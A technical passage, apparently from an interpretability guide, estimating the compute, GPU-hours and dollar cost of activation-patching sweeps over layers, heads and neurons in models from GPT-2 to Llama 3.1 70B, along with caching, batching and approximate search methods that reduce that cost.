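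### Patching pairs of layers

Sweeping over pairs is much easier with layers than with heads. In *Patches of Nonlinearity*, Bigoulaeva, Rohweder and colleagues (2026) swept over pairs of layers to find where language models store instructions such as "Given an animal, state its most typical associated color." They gave the model a question with a filler token in place of the instruction. They then replaced the residual stream at the filler token with its value from the instruction's last token in a complete prompt, and measured how much the right answer rose in the model's ranking of next tokens.

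Bigoulaeva and colleagues patched each layer on its own and every pair of layers in two sizes of OLMo 2. The 1-billion-parameter model has 16 layers, which form 120 pairs. With 100 samples per task, that makes 13,600 patched runs per task. The 7-billion-parameter model has 32 layers and takes 52,800 runs. They report that their patching experiments took an average of 4 hours per task for the smaller model and 24 hours for the larger one. The same sweep on Llama 3.1 70B would take 324,000 runs per task.

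The best pairs had a larger effect than the sum of their members' separate effects. For example, on the question of whether an animal can fly, patching layers 3 and 7 of the smaller model together worked much better than patching either alone. The layer 7 patch overwrites what the layer 3 patch left at that position, but attention in the layers between can already have carried the earlier patch's effect to later tokens.

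Bigoulaeva and colleagues confirmed the pattern with statistical tests, but only for the ten combinations with the largest average effects on each task. Combinations selected this way are more likely to exceed the sum of their parts, so the tests do not show that pairs of layers generally reinforce each other. The complete grid is still useful, because a researcher who patched only single layers, or only pairs of the strongest single layers, could have missed the best combinations.

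## What the passes cost in computation and GPU-hours

The computation a sweep needs depends on the model and the prompt length as well as the number of forward passes. A pass through Llama 3.1 70B takes more than 500 times as much computation as a pass through GPT-2 small on the same prompt. Within one model, a pass over 1,024 tokens takes about 70 times as much as a pass over 15.

### The computation in one pass

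A forward pass consists mostly of multiplying vectors by matrices of weights. For each token, the model multiplies each weight by one number and adds the product to a running sum. A FLOP is one addition or multiplication, so this takes two FLOP per parameter per token.

Attention adds a second term. For every pair of positions, the heads of a layer compare a query with a key, which takes 2 × width FLOP in total, where width is the length of the residual stream vector. Averaging the values takes the same amount again. Together:

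FLOP per pass ≈ 2 × parameters × tokens + 4 × layers × width × tokens²

Nanda uses the same two terms to estimate how running time grows with model size and prompt length. The second term is an upper limit, because software that skips pairs where a position would read from a later one does half the computation.

| Model | Parameters | First term, 15 tokens | First term, 1,024 tokens | Attention adds, 1,024 tokens |
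|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 124 million | 3.7 × 10⁹ | 2.5 × 10¹¹ | 15% |
| GPT-2 XL | 1.56 billion | 4.7 × 10¹⁰ | 3.2 × 10¹² | 10% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8 billion | 2.4 × 10¹¹ | 1.6 × 10¹³ | 3% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 70 billion | 2.1 × 10¹² | 1.4 × 10¹⁴ | 2% |

On the short prompt, attention adds about 0.2 percent or less to the computation. Its share is smaller in larger models because the weight matrices grow with the square of the width, while the attention term grows linearly. In Llama 3.1 70B, the attention term equals the weight-matrix term at about 53,000 tokens. The estimates below leave attention out.

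The parameter count includes the table that turns tokens into vectors, although looking up a vector takes no arithmetic. GPT-2 reuses this table to calculate the logits, so counting it once is correct. Llama 3.1 has a separate table for the logits, so the formula counts both tables and overstates the computation in a pass by about 7 percent for the 8B model and less than 2 percent for the 70B model.

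The computation per pass in a mixture-of-experts model depends on the number of parameters active for each token, not the total. DeepSeek-V3 activates 37 billion, so a pass takes about half as much computation as one through Llama 3.1 70B.

### Why model size counts twice

A larger model has more nodes to patch, and each patched run takes more computation. The effect on a neuron sweep follows from three proportions:

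parameters ∝ layers × width²

neurons ∝ layers × width

FLOP for the sweep ∝ neurons × parameters ∝ layers² × width³

If the number of layers and the width both double, the model has 8 times as many parameters and 4 times as many neurons. A neuron sweep then needs 4 times as many forward passes, each taking 8 times as much computation, so the total rises 32-fold. Since 32 = 8^(5/3), the computation for a neuron sweep grows as the number of parameters to the power 5/3. A layer sweep needs only twice as many passes, so its computation rises 16-fold, or 8^(4/3).

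These exponents apply when depth and width grow together. Doubling only the number of layers doubles the parameter count and quadruples the computation for a neuron sweep, an exponent of 2. Doubling only the width gives 4 times as many parameters and takes 8 times as much computation, an exponent of 1.5. At a given number of parameters, a deep, narrow model takes more computation to sweep than a shallow, wide one.

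The rule works well for the models in the table, even though they come from different developers. Llama 3.1 70B has 565 times as many parameters as GPT-2 small. The power of 5/3 predicts that a neuron sweep takes about 38,600 times as much computation, and the actual ratio is 35,100. For layers, the predicted ratio is 4,700 and the actual one is 3,800. Head sweeps follow the neuron rule if head size stays the same. Llama's heads are twice as large as GPT-2's, so it has half as many as it would at GPT-2's head size, and the actual ratio is 20,100.

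The number of edges grows with the square of the number of heads, so the computation for an edge sweep grows as the number of parameters to the power 7/3. At the speed assumed below, patching each edge at all positions at once on the short prompt takes 0.3 seconds of GPU time for GPT-2 small. For Llama 3.1 70B, it takes 24 hours if query heads share their keys and values, and 58 hours if each query head has its own copy.

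### Why prompt length counts twice

When the researcher patches every position separately, computation grows with the square of the prompt length, because each additional token adds nodes to patch and makes every pass longer. The long prompt is 68 times as long as the short one, so its sweep takes 68² ≈ 4,600 times as much computation. Shortening a prompt from 20 tokens to 15 reduces computation by 44 percent.

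Patching each site at all positions at once removes one of these two factors of prompt length, so the cost grows linearly with length. For very long prompts, the attention term adds another factor of length, and the cost of a position-by-position sweep grows nearly as the cube of the length.

### GPU time for the reference sweeps

The GPU-hour estimates here assume that Nvidia's H100, a data-centre GPU released in 2022, runs at 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second. This is about 40 percent of its peak in 16-bit arithmetic, which is about 9.9 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second. Real programs reach only part of the peak because the chip also has to move data and wait for other operations to finish. Meta reports that it used 38 to 43 percent of the peak when it trained Llama 3.1 405B.

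GPU time = patched runs × FLOP per pass / (4 × 10¹⁴)

For the neurons of Llama 3.1 70B on one short pair, this gives:

34,406,400 × 2.1 × 10¹² = 7.2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP

7.2 × 10¹⁹ / (4 × 10¹⁴) ≈ 181,000 seconds ≈ 50 hours

The table shows the time on a single GPU for sweeps that patch every position separately. It omits the two unpatched runs per pair, which are too few to matter.

| Model and sites | 15 tokens, 1 pair | 15 tokens, 100 pairs | 1,024 tokens, 1 pair | 1,024 tokens, 100 pairs |
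|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, layers | 0.002 s | 0.2 s | 8 s | 13 min |
| GPT-2 small, heads | 0.02 s | 2 s | 94 s | 2.6 h |
| GPT-2 small, neurons | 5 s | 9 min | 6.7 h | 666 h |
| GPT-2 XL, layers | 0.08 s | 8 s | 6.5 min | 11 h |
| GPT-2 XL, heads | 2 s | 3.5 min | 2.7 h | 273 h |
| GPT-2 XL, neurons | 9 min | 15 h | 698 h | 69,800 h |
| Llama 3.1 8B, layers | 0.3 s | 29 s | 22 min | 37 h |
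| Llama 3.1 8B, heads | 9 s | 15 min | 12 h | 1,190 h |
| Llama 3.1 8B, neurons | 1.1 h | 115 h | 5,340 h | 534,000 h |
| Llama 3.1 70B, layers | 6 s | 11 min | 8.2 h | 816 h |
| Llama 3.1 70B, heads | 7 min | 11 h | 522 h | 52,200 h |
| Llama 3.1 70B, neurons | 50 h | 5,020 h | 234,000 h | 23.4 million h |

Patched runs are independent, so a researcher can divide them among any number of GPUs. Running on eight GPUs cuts the 50 hours to about 6 but uses the same number of GPU-hours.

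Patching each site at all positions at once takes much less computation than patching each position separately. For one short pair, patching every head in Llama 3.1 70B (5,120 in total) takes 27 seconds, and patching every neuron takes 3.3 hours. For one long pair, the heads take 31 minutes and the neurons take 228 hours.

Patching sparse-autoencoder features saves a similar amount of time while still patching each position separately. With 100 active features per layer and token, as in the earlier example, patching the active features of Llama 3.1 70B takes 11 to 21 minutes instead of 50 hours on the short prompt, and 820 to 1,630 hours instead of 234,000 on the long one. DeepSeek-V3 also needs less time than its size suggests. Patching every active neuron at every position takes about 13 hours if both short prompts use the same experts.

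Most published sweeps fall at the low end of this range. Vaidvanathan and colleagues needed 290,000 passes through GPT-2 small, which take about 3 seconds at 15 tokens per prompt. The causal traces that Meng and colleagues ran on GPT-2 XL take about 42 minutes, if their prompts also averaged 15 tokens. The sweep by Todd and colleagues on Llama 2 70B would take longer because each prompt contains ten examples. With 100 tokens per prompt and 18 tasks, it would take 22 hours.

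### What the sweeps cost in dollars

H100 rental prices vary with the provider and the contract. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reports that in mid-October 2026 an index of actual transactions at cloud companies that specialise in GPUs stood at $2.74 per GPU-hour, while the median advertised price was $3.53, based on 36 listings from 34 providers. A round price of $3 lies between the two.

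| Model and sites, every position | 15 tokens, 1 pair | 15 tokens, 100 pairs | 1,024 tokens, 1 pair | 1,024 tokens, 100 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, neurons | under $0.01 | $0.43 | $20 | $2,000 |
| GPT-2 XL, neurons | $0.45 | $45 | $2,100 | $209,000 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, heads | under $0.01 | $0.77 | $36 | $3,600 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, neurons | $3.40 | $344 | $16,000 | $1.6 million |
| Llama 3.1 70B, layers | under $0.01 | $0.53 | $24 | $2,400 |
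| Llama 3.1 70B, heads | $0.34 | $34 | $1,600 | $157,000 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, neurons | $151 | $15,100 | $702,000 | $70 million |

A head sweep on the largest model therefore costs less than a dollar for a short prompt pair, and a neuron sweep on the same pair costs on the order of $100. With the long prompt, the neuron sweep is too expensive for nearly all academic groups.

Changes in GPU prices have a small effect on the cost compared with the choice of prompt. SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* lists an H100 price of $6.62 per hour for the second half of 2023 and prices between $2.79 and $2.90 from July 2025 to March 2026. That decline saves less than shortening the prompt by 40 percent would.

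Newer chips mainly save time. 정 (2026) reports in the Korean news article *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑* that the H100 rented for $3.28 an hour on one trading platform in early September 2026, and the newer B200 for $6.75. The B200's peak speed in 16-bit arithmetic is about 2.3 times that of the H100. At equal utilisation, it would finish a sweep in less than half the time, but the sweep would cost only about 10 percent less. The H100 price on that platform had risen by 22 percent in a month, so a 10 percent saving can easily disappear.

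### Comparison with training runs

An exhaustive neuron sweep of a 70-billion-parameter model on a single pair of 1,024-token prompts takes 3.4 × 10²³ FLOP. That is slightly more than the 3.1 × 10²³ FLOP OpenAI needed to train GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters and was the largest language model of its kind in 2020.

With 100 pairs, the sweep takes 3.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, close to the 3.8 × 10²⁵ that Meta reports for training Llama 3.1 405B. It would run for two months on 16,000 GPUs, about as many as Meta used.

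The sweep on one long pair takes about 5 percent of the computation used to train Llama 3.1 70B. It passes 2.35 billion × 1,024 = 2.4 trillion tokens through the model. Training also requires a backward pass, which Nanda estimates takes about twice as much computation as a forward pass, so training on one token takes about as much computation as running three tokens in the sweep. The sweep is therefore equivalent to training on 0.8 trillion tokens, and Meta trained the model on about 15 trillion. Sweeping 19 long pairs would take about as much computation as the whole training run.

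On the short prompt, the same calculation gives 0.17 billion training tokens for one pair and 17 billion for 100 pairs, so the sweep with 100 pairs takes about 0.1 percent of the computation used for training. Model size affects the comparison only through the number of neurons, because it changes the computation per token by the same factor in training and in a sweep.

### Why short prompts leave the GPU waiting

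The estimates so far hold only if the GPU is always busy with arithmetic. Running short prompts one at a time leaves its arithmetic units idle much of the time, because the GPU has to read every weight from memory for each pass, however few tokens it processes.

In 16-bit precision, each parameter takes two bytes, so the weights of Llama 3.1 70B fill about 140 GB. An H100 has 80 GB of memory, so the model needs at least two. At a memory bandwidth of about 3.35 × 10¹² bytes per second, reading all the weights once takes 42 milliseconds of GPU time, while the arithmetic for 15 tokens takes 5 milliseconds. Reading the weights on every pass therefore raises the neuron sweep on one short pair from 50 to about 400 GPU-hours.

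The sweep can take more GPU-hours if the software puts the first half of the layers on one GPU and the second half on another. With one prompt at a time, each GPU sits idle while the other works. The researcher still pays for both, and the sweep takes 800 GPU-hours.

Batching solves most of this. If the GPU processes several prompts together, it can use each weight for all their tokens after reading it once. The arithmetic takes as long as the reading when:

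2 × parameters × tokens / speed = bytes per parameter × parameters / bandwidth

The number of parameters cancels out. With two bytes per parameter, the required number of tokens is simply the speed divided by the bandwidth:

tokens per batch = (4 × 10¹⁴) / (3.35 × 10¹²) ≈ 120

That is eight prompts of 15 tokens. At the H100's peak speed, the same calculation gives 295 tokens, or 20 prompts, so a batch of 32 leaves some margin. A single 1,024-token prompt exceeds both thresholds, so batching such prompts brings little benefit in a large model.

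A researcher can fill a batch by patching the same node on many prompt pairs, which is easy to program and works well with 100 pairs of equal length. With only one pair, the researcher has to fill the batch with copies of the same prompt and patch a different node in each. This requires code that applies a separate patch to each copy, but the results are the same as patching the nodes one at a time, apart from rounding.

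### Overheads in small models

Small models need larger batches to spread software overhead across more inputs. An H100 reads the 0.25 GB of weights in GPT-2 small in less than 0.1 milliseconds, but a pass consists of hundreds of separate operations, and the software takes a few microseconds or more to start each one. Libraries that save or overwrite activations add further work between operations.

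If this overhead made every pass take at least 5 milliseconds, running the 552,960 neuron patches of the short prompt one at a time would take 46 minutes instead of 5 seconds. The arithmetic for one prompt takes 9 microseconds, so a batch would need about 540 prompts for the arithmetic to take as long as the overhead. At this model size, the quality of the code can affect the running time more than the choice of GPU.

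Researchers often run small models in 32-bit arithmetic because rounding errors at lower precision can hide the tiny effects of single neurons. The H100's peak speed is about 15 times lower in ordinary 32-bit arithmetic than in 16-bit. This slowdown is acceptable for GPT-2 small on short prompts, where 5 seconds become little more than a minute, but it could lengthen a neuron sweep on a large model from days to weeks.

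### How memory limits the batch

GPU memory limits batch size, because the GPU has to store what it computes for each prompt. Llama 3.1 has a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, so the logits for all positions of a 1,024-token prompt take 263 MB in 16-bit precision. Most patching metrics need only the logits at the final position, which take 0.26 MB.

The saved activations also take up GPU memory. A neuron sweep on Llama 3.1 70B needs the clean value of every neuron at every position, which takes 69 MB for a short prompt and 4.7 GB for a long one. Two H100s have only about 20 GB left after loading the weights. Saving the activations for 100 long prompts at once would take 470 GB, so the researcher can either finish one pair before starting the next or keep the saved values in CPU memory and copy them to the GPUs one layer at a time.

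Storing the weights in 8 bits instead of 16 halves their size to 70 GB. The model then fits on one H100, though with little room for anything else. However, the lower precision slightly changes the model, so the sweep measures effects in the changed version. Mixture-of-experts models are harder to fit, because the GPUs have to hold all the experts, including those a prompt does not use. Even at one byte per parameter, DeepSeek-V3 takes 671 GB, more than the 640 GB on a machine with eight H100s.

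### Running times in published work

Bigoulaeva and colleagues ran their layer sweeps on uncompressed OLMo 2 models, using H100 and A100 GPUs. Each task took 4 hours on the 1-billion-parameter model and 24 hours on the 7-billion-parameter model, which works out to 1.1 and 1.6 seconds per patched run, respectively.

On a 30-token prompt, the arithmetic would take about 0.2 milliseconds for the smaller model and 1.1 milliseconds for the larger one. Both experiments were therefore more than a thousand times slower than the formula predicts. The larger model has about five times as many parameters, but its time per run was only 1.5 times as long. This suggests that most of the time was overhead that hardly depends on model size. The totals may include work other than the patched runs, but that is unlikely to explain a thousandfold gap.

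The benchmark by Mueller and colleagues shows a similar gap. With 15 tokens per prompt, a full edge sweep of Qwen 2.5 0.5B on the name task takes 1.8 billion runs, or about 19 hours of arithmetic on one H100. The benchmark's limit is a week, yet exact patching still had to use fewer examples.

The computation a method needs can also limit how carefully researchers tune it. In *APP*, Andersen, Rudman and colleagues (2025) automated path patching between attention heads and tested it on four models with 100 samples for each of five tasks. The search starts at the logits, and every head that passes two thresholds becomes a new target for patches from earlier heads. The researchers list four values for each threshold, or 16 combinations, but report that the computation needed for path patching on large models such as Qwen 2.5 7B restricted their search for good settings.

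Qwen 2.5 7B has 784 heads, and one circuit found for the name task contains 121 of them. If each of those 121 can receive input from half of the model's other heads, the search takes roughly 48,000 patches per sample, or 4.8 million for 100 samples. With the task's 21-token prompts, the arithmetic alone would take about an hour for one combination of thresholds on one task. With overheads like those in the OLMo experiments, the search would take weeks.

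Andersen and colleagues first discarded heads that looked unimportant, based on their weights and on how much their activations differed between the prompts. This removed 56 percent of the heads on average and reduced the computation by a factor of 2.5 to 15. The computation can fall by more than the share of discarded heads because it depends on the number of pairs of heads, and keeping 44 percent of the heads leaves only about 19 percent of the pairs. The reduced search was less accurate. Its circuits restored 70 percent of the original logit difference on average, compared with 76 percent for the full search, and it missed some of the heads that the full search found.

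Because overheads vary so much, timing a few batches gives a better forecast than the formula. If a batch of 32 short prompts takes 0.3 seconds on two GPUs holding Llama 3.1 70B, the 34.4 million neuron patches will take 90 hours, or 179 GPU-hours. That is 3.6 times the estimate in the table and would cost about $540.

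## Getting the same exact results with less computation

The GPU-hours above assume that every patched run recomputes every layer at every position. Most of this work repeats values that the unpatched run already computed. Storing and reusing those values avoids the repeated work without changing any measured effect. Kramár and colleagues measure computation in whole forward passes, so their figures don't include this reduction.

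In the first example, a patch at position 10 before layer 5 of GPT-2 small can change activations in only seven layers at five positions. If the unit of work is one layer at one position, a full pass takes 12 × 15 = 180 units, and this patched run needs 7 × 5 = 35.

### Restarting at the patched layer

A patch cannot change the layers before it. The researcher therefore saves the residual stream at the start of every layer during the unpatched run. Each patched run then starts from the saved stream at the patched layer. In a model with L layers, a patch at the start of layer l (numbered from 0) leaves L − l layers to run. Averaged over all layers:

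share of layers rerun = (L + 1) / (2L)

This is 54 percent for GPT-2 small and 51 percent for Llama 3.1 70B.

Neuron patches can start one layer later. Patching a neuron changes the stream only by a multiple of that neuron's output weights, so the researcher can calculate the new stream directly:

patched stream = corrupted stream after the layer + (clean value − corrupted value) × output weights

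The run continues from the next layer, which lowers the average share to (L − 1) / (2L), or 46 and 49 percent for the same two models. After a patch to a neuron in the last layer, only the final normalisation and the logits still have to be computed.

The saving is larger for edges. A patch to an edge changes only what the later component receives, so the run can restart at that component's layer. Later layers have more incoming edges, so the average share of layers rerun approaches one third in deep models. For Llama 3.1 70B, this shortens the edge sweep on the short prompt from 24 hours to 8, or from 58 to 20 if each query head has its own keys and values. Patching two components together saves less, because the run has to restart at the earlier one and rerun about two thirds of the layers on average.

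### Reusing earlier positions

Attention heads never read from later positions, so a patch cannot affect any position before it. The patched run still needs the keys and values from those earlier positions, but they are the same as in the unpatched run and can be reused. Text-generation software already stores them in a key-value cache to avoid recomputing the prompt for every new token.

With P positions numbered from 0, a patch at position p leaves P − p positions to compute. Averaged over all patch positions, this is (P + 1) / (2P) of the positions, or 53 percent for 15 tokens and 50 percent for 1,024. The saving does not apply to models such as BERT, because every position can read from every other.

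An exhaustive sweep combines every layer with every position, so the two shares multiply. For the neurons of Llama 3.1 70B on the long prompt:

(79 / 160) × (1,025 / 2,048) = 0.247

About a quarter of the computation remains. On the short prompt, the share is 26 percent.

The saving is much larger when researchers patch only the final token, as Todd and colleagues did in Llama 2 70B, because each patched run then needs to process only one token instead of the whole prompt. With 100 tokens per prompt, reusing the results for earlier tokens and restarting at the patched layer would cut the arithmetic time for their sweep from 22 hours to about 7 minutes.

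Patching a site at all positions at once saves less computation. The patch can change the residual stream from the first position where the prompts differ onward, so the researcher can reuse only the positions before that.

### How much the researcher has to store

For Llama 3.1 70B and a prompt of 1,024 tokens, the residual stream at the start of every layer takes:

80 layers × 1,024 positions × 8,192 numbers × 2 bytes = 1.34 GB

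The keys and values take less, because each layer has only 8 key-value heads with vectors of 128 numbers:

80 layers × 1,024 positions × 2 × 8 × 128 numbers × 2 bytes = 0.34 GB

After loading the weights, two H100s have roughly 20 GB left, which easily fits the 1.7 GB total and the 4.7 GB of clean neuron values. If the software stored separate keys and values for all 64 query heads, they would take 2.7 GB instead of 0.34 GB. A sweep in both directions needs stored values from both unpatched runs, because denoising restarts from the corrupted run and noising restarts from the clean one.

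Batching can use much more memory. If the software copies the stored keys and values for each run in a batch of 32, the copies take up to 10.7 GB. Letting all the runs read the same copy avoids this extra memory use.

### Skipping patches that must have zero effect

If an activation has the same value in both unpatched runs, patching it changes nothing, so the researcher can skip that patch. Comparing the saved values identifies these activations without extra passes. Examples include sparse-autoencoder features that are inactive in both runs and activations at token positions before the prompts first differ.

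Skipping positions 0 to 9 of the example pair cuts the residual stream sweep of GPT-2 small from 180 patched runs to 60. Before layer 0, the vectors at positions 11 to 14 are also identical in both prompts, because the tokens are the same and no head has moved any information yet. Patching position 10 at that point reproduces the clean run. The researcher therefore knows the results of these five runs in advance, which leaves 55 to compute.

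Skipping positions also makes the remaining runs shorter. The 60 runs each recompute an average of 3 positions and 6.5 layers, or 19.5 units of work. Together they take 1,170 units, the same as 6.5 full passes. The original sweep needed 180 full passes, so the computation falls by a factor of about 28.

In the last layer, patching a head output, MLP output or neuron at any position before the final one cannot change the metric, because the metric depends only on the final position's output. Patching keys, values or the residual stream at the start of that layer can still change it, because the final position attends to earlier positions. Skipping the last-layer neuron patches that have no effect removes 7.8 percent of the neuron patches in GPT-2 small on the short prompt and 1.2 percent in Llama 3.1 70B on the long one. This saves almost no computation if the researcher already restarts at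 the patched layer, since no layers remain to run after those patches.

The model also only has to compute the logits that the metric uses. The logit difference in the name task uses two logits at one position, while a standard pass computes a logit for each of GPT-2's 50,257 vocabulary entries at all 15 positions. Computing all of these logits accounts for about 31 percent of the arithmetic in a GPT-2 small pass, but only 1.5 percent in Llama 3.1 70B.

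### Batching runs that start at the same layer

Partial runs process fewer tokens, so a batch needs more of them to keep the GPU busy. An H100 needs roughly 120 tokens per batch, which takes 8 full runs on the short prompt, 40 runs that recompute 3 positions each, or 120 runs that recompute only the last position.

Runs patched in the same layer batch well because they all start from the same saved residual stream and pass through the same later layers. The researcher copies the stream once for each run, applies a different patch to each copy, and sends the copies through the rest of the model as one batch. If the runs also share a position, they have the same number of tokens to recompute. Llama 3.1 70B has 28,672 neurons per layer, so each combination of layer and position has enough runs to fill many batches, even with a single prompt pair.

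GPT-2 small has only 12 heads per layer, too few to fill a batch at the final position. The researcher can combine several prompt pairs or let the batch grow as it moves through the model. A growing batch starts with the runs patched in layer 0 and adds the runs patched in each later layer when it reaches that layer. All runs reach the logits together, and the GPU reads each layer's weights only once. In the residual stream sweep on the example pair, the batch would grow by 5 runs per layer to 60.

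Changing the batch can slightly change the results, because the GPU may add the same numbers in a different order. This matters most in mixture-of-experts models, where it can change which experts the model uses. For example, TransformerLens' *Special Cases* reports that when Mixtral, one such model, ran in 16-bit precision, its logit errors relative to the default version of the model had a standard deviation of about 0.002. The effect of a single neuron can easily be smaller than that. Including an unpatched copy in every batch gives a baseline with similar rounding.

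### What current tools support

The original model class in TransformerLens supports both kinds of partial run. TransformerLens' *transformer_lens.HookedTransformer* documents a `start_at_layer` option, which takes a saved residual stream and runs the model from the chosen layer. Another option accepts a cache of stored keys and values. According to TransformerLens' *transformer_lens.past_key_value_caching*, a researcher can freeze this cache to run many inputs that begin the same way. A researcher who uses both options together has to supply the attention mask, which marks the positions to ignore, by hand. The library's ready-made patching functions use neither option and run the whole model for every node, so researchers have to write their own sweep to use them.

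Version 3 of the library introduced a new class that lacks the first option, so passing a value for `start_at_layer` produces an error. According to TransformerLens' *transformer_lens.model_bridge.bridge module*, the new class runs the original model code from Hugging Face, a widely used model library, and this code controls the loop over the layers. The change helps with other work because TransformerLens previously had to reimplement each type of model, and any deviation from the original could introduce bugs. The old class still works in version 3, but the developers plan to remove it in the next major version.

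NNsight, a library for reading and editing the internal values of any PyTorch model, can skip a layer and use an output the researcher supplies instead. To restart at layer 5, the researcher skips layers 0 to 4 and supplies the saved residual stream as the output of layer 4. Components inside the skipped layers can't be patched, but this doesn't matter here because the patch is in a later layer. NNsight can also combine several prompts in one pass and apply different edits to each.

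Another NNsight command stops a run early. nnterp's *NNsight Best Practices* reports that this often makes runs 2 to 5 times faster when a researcher needs only activations from the middle of the model. Stopping early does not help with patched runs, which have to reach the logits.

The same NNsight code can run on the National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), a service that keeps large models loaded for many researchers to share. A researcher can send several runs as one request, so they wait in the queue only once. Later runs can use activations from earlier ones without the researcher having to download them. This reduces waiting and data transfer but not the arithmetic in each run.

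Newer tools build on inference engines, which are programs that serve language models to many users quickly. Goodfire notes that the optimisations behind this speed make it harder to collect activations. Plug-ins for the engine vLLM address this problem. *vLLM Hook v1* (2026) presents a plug-in that can read and alter selected internal states with little slowdown during text generation. The plug-in keeps vLLM's CUDA graphs, which are recorded sequences of GPU operations that can be launched together instead of one at a time.

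*vLLM-Lens* describes a plug-in that can apply different operations to different prompts in the same batch, as a sweep on a single pair requires. The plug-in works only with the residual stream, but that would be enough for exact neuron patches if the researcher can restrict the change to one position, because patching a neuron amounts to adding a vector to the stream.

vLLM-Lens was 8 times as fast as ordinary Hugging Face code and 45 times as fast as TransformerLens in a test that generated 1,000 texts with a 30-billion-parameter model and saved the activations of one layer. Both speedups exceed the fourfold saving from partial runs. However, inference engines specialise in generating text, and a patched run only needs the logits for one token, so the gain for a sweep could be much smaller.

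vLLM can also reuse keys and values automatically when prompts begin with the same tokens. This is useful for positions before the patch, but the keys and values after it depend on the patch as well as the tokens. If the engine reused them for a run with a different patch, the measured effect would be wrong. The researcher has to make sure that the engine shares only the unpatched part, or turn the feature off.

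### How far the savings go

The table shows the GPU time for patching every neuron of Llama 3.1 70B at every position that can affect the result, on one pair of 1,024-token prompts.

| Tokens from the first difference to the end | Neuron nodes | Full runs | Partial runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 2.35 billion | 234,000 h | 58,000 h |
| 512 | 1.17 billion | 117,000 h | 14,500 h |
| 100 | 229 million | 22,800 h | 560 h |
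| 15 | 34 million | 3,400 h | 13 h |

With partial runs, the computation depends almost entirely on the number of tokens from the first difference onward. If the prompts differ only in the last 15 tokens, the sweep takes about as much arithmetic as one on a 15-token prompt that differs from the start. The shared text adds only the initial unpatched run and a little extra attention. Researchers who need a long context can save a lot of computation by placing the difference near the end, if the task allows it. In the factual prompts that Meng and colleagues used, the subject often comes first, so there is little or no shared text to skip.

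If the prompts differ from the beginning, restarting at the patched layer and reusing earlier positions cut the computation only by a factor of about four. The neuron sweep still takes 58,000 GPU-hours, or about $173,000 at $3 per hour. Doubling the prompt length still quadruples the computation, as it does with full runs.

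## Estimating the effects with far fewer passes

Reusing stored values cuts the computation by a factor of about four if the prompts differ from the start. To save much more, a researcher has to leave most nodes unpatched. The usual approach is to estimate which nodes matter with little computation, then patch only the most promising ones to measure their effects exactly. Kramár and colleagues call the second step verification. It reveals nodes whose effects were overestimated but not those whose effects were underestimated, because the researcher never patches the latter.

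### From coarse to fine

A coarse-to-fine search patches large units first, such as whole MLP outputs, and then patches the nodes inside the units that had a large effect:

runs = large units + important units × nodes per unit

Suppose a researcher is looking for important neurons in Llama 3.1 70B on one pair of 15-token prompts. Patching 80 MLP outputs at 15 positions takes 1,200 runs. If ten of these outputs have a clear effect, patching their neurons one at a time takes another 10 × 28,672 = 286,720 runs. The total is 287,920 runs, about 120 times fewer than the 34.4 million in the exhaustive sweep, and GPU time falls from 50 hours to 25 minutes. A search for heads can start with the attention outputs in the same way. If ten of those have a clear effect, it needs 1,200 + 10 × 64 = 1,840 runs instead of 76,800.

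Nearly all the runs in the neuron search go into the last step. The researcher could reduce them by dividing the neurons of each important MLP output into 128 groups of 224, patching each group, and then patching individual neurons only in the groups that matter. If three groups per output matter, the search takes 1,200 + 10 × (128 + 3 × 224) = 9,200 runs.

The search fails when effects inside a unit cancel. Suppose one neuron raises the logit difference by 0.5, another neuron in the same MLP lowers it by 0.5, and the rest do nothing. Patching the MLP output then has no effect, so the researcher never looks inside, although both neurons matter. In the name task, head 0 in layer 10 of GPT-2 small copies the right name to the output and head 7 in the same layer lowers that name's logit, so their effects partly cancel when a researcher patches the layer's whole attention output. Looking inside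 more units helps only if the cancellation is incomplete.

### Grouping nodes at random

Kramár and colleagues tested three methods that group nodes at random instead of by layer. All three assume that effects are roughly additive:

effect of patching a group ≈ sum of the effects of its nodes

Strong interactions, like those between groups of heads in the name task, break this assumption.

The method they call Blocks shuffles the nodes into blocks of a fixed size and patches each block once. It then goes through the blocks in order of their effects, largest first, and patches every node in them separately until the budget runs out. If each important node is in a different block and those blocks come first, the count is:

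runs = nodes / block size + important nodes × block size

The search takes the fewest runs when the block size is √(nodes / important nodes). For ten important nodes among 34.4 million, the best size is about 1,850, and the search takes about 37,000 runs. Kramár and colleagues tried smaller blocks of 2 to 250 nodes. With blocks of 250, the same search takes about 140,000 runs.

Large blocks make important nodes harder to detect because the small effects of the other nodes add up. If those effects have random signs, their sum grows with the square root of the block size. Just to equal that sum, a node's effect has to be 43 times as large as an ordinary one in a block of 1,850 nodes, and 16 times as large in a block of 250.

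Effects are much less likely to cancel out in random blocks than in layers. Two neurons in the same MLP at the same position always share a unit in a coarse-to-fine search, but they have only about a 1 in 19,000 chance of sharing a random block of 1,850.

The hierarchical version groups small blocks into larger ones. It repeatedly takes the block with the largest effect, splits it into three and patches each part. If only one of the 34.4 million nodes had any effect, three runs at each of 16 levels would find it in 48 runs. Three is the whole number of parts that minimizes the number of runs per level times the number of levels. But the upper levels depend heavily on additivity. With 12 levels, the most that Kramár and colleagues tried, the largest blocks contain 531,441 nodes. If other nodes in a block cancel an important node's effect at any level, the search leaves that block until late.

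Random subsets make every run informative about every node. Each run patches a new random selection that includes each node with a small probability, such as 1 percent. The estimate for a node is:

estimated effect = average result with the node patched − average result without it

If effects are additive, the standard error on a single prompt pair is:

standard error = √(sum of the squared effects of the other nodes / runs)

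Suppose ten neuron nodes each have an effect of 0.5 and the other 34.4 million each have an effect of 0.001. Using the earlier threshold for the largest chance effect, about 5,100 runs are enough for the ten to stand out, which takes 27 seconds of GPU time on Llama 3.1 70B. But each run patches about 344,000 nodes at once, and their combined effect may not be close to the sum of their individual effects.

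Kramár and colleagues prove that, if nodes interact only in pairs, the estimate for a node is off by the selection probability times the sum of that node's interactions with all other nodes. This is one reason to select few nodes at a time. They used probabilities of 1 and 3 percent after finding that larger values did worse.

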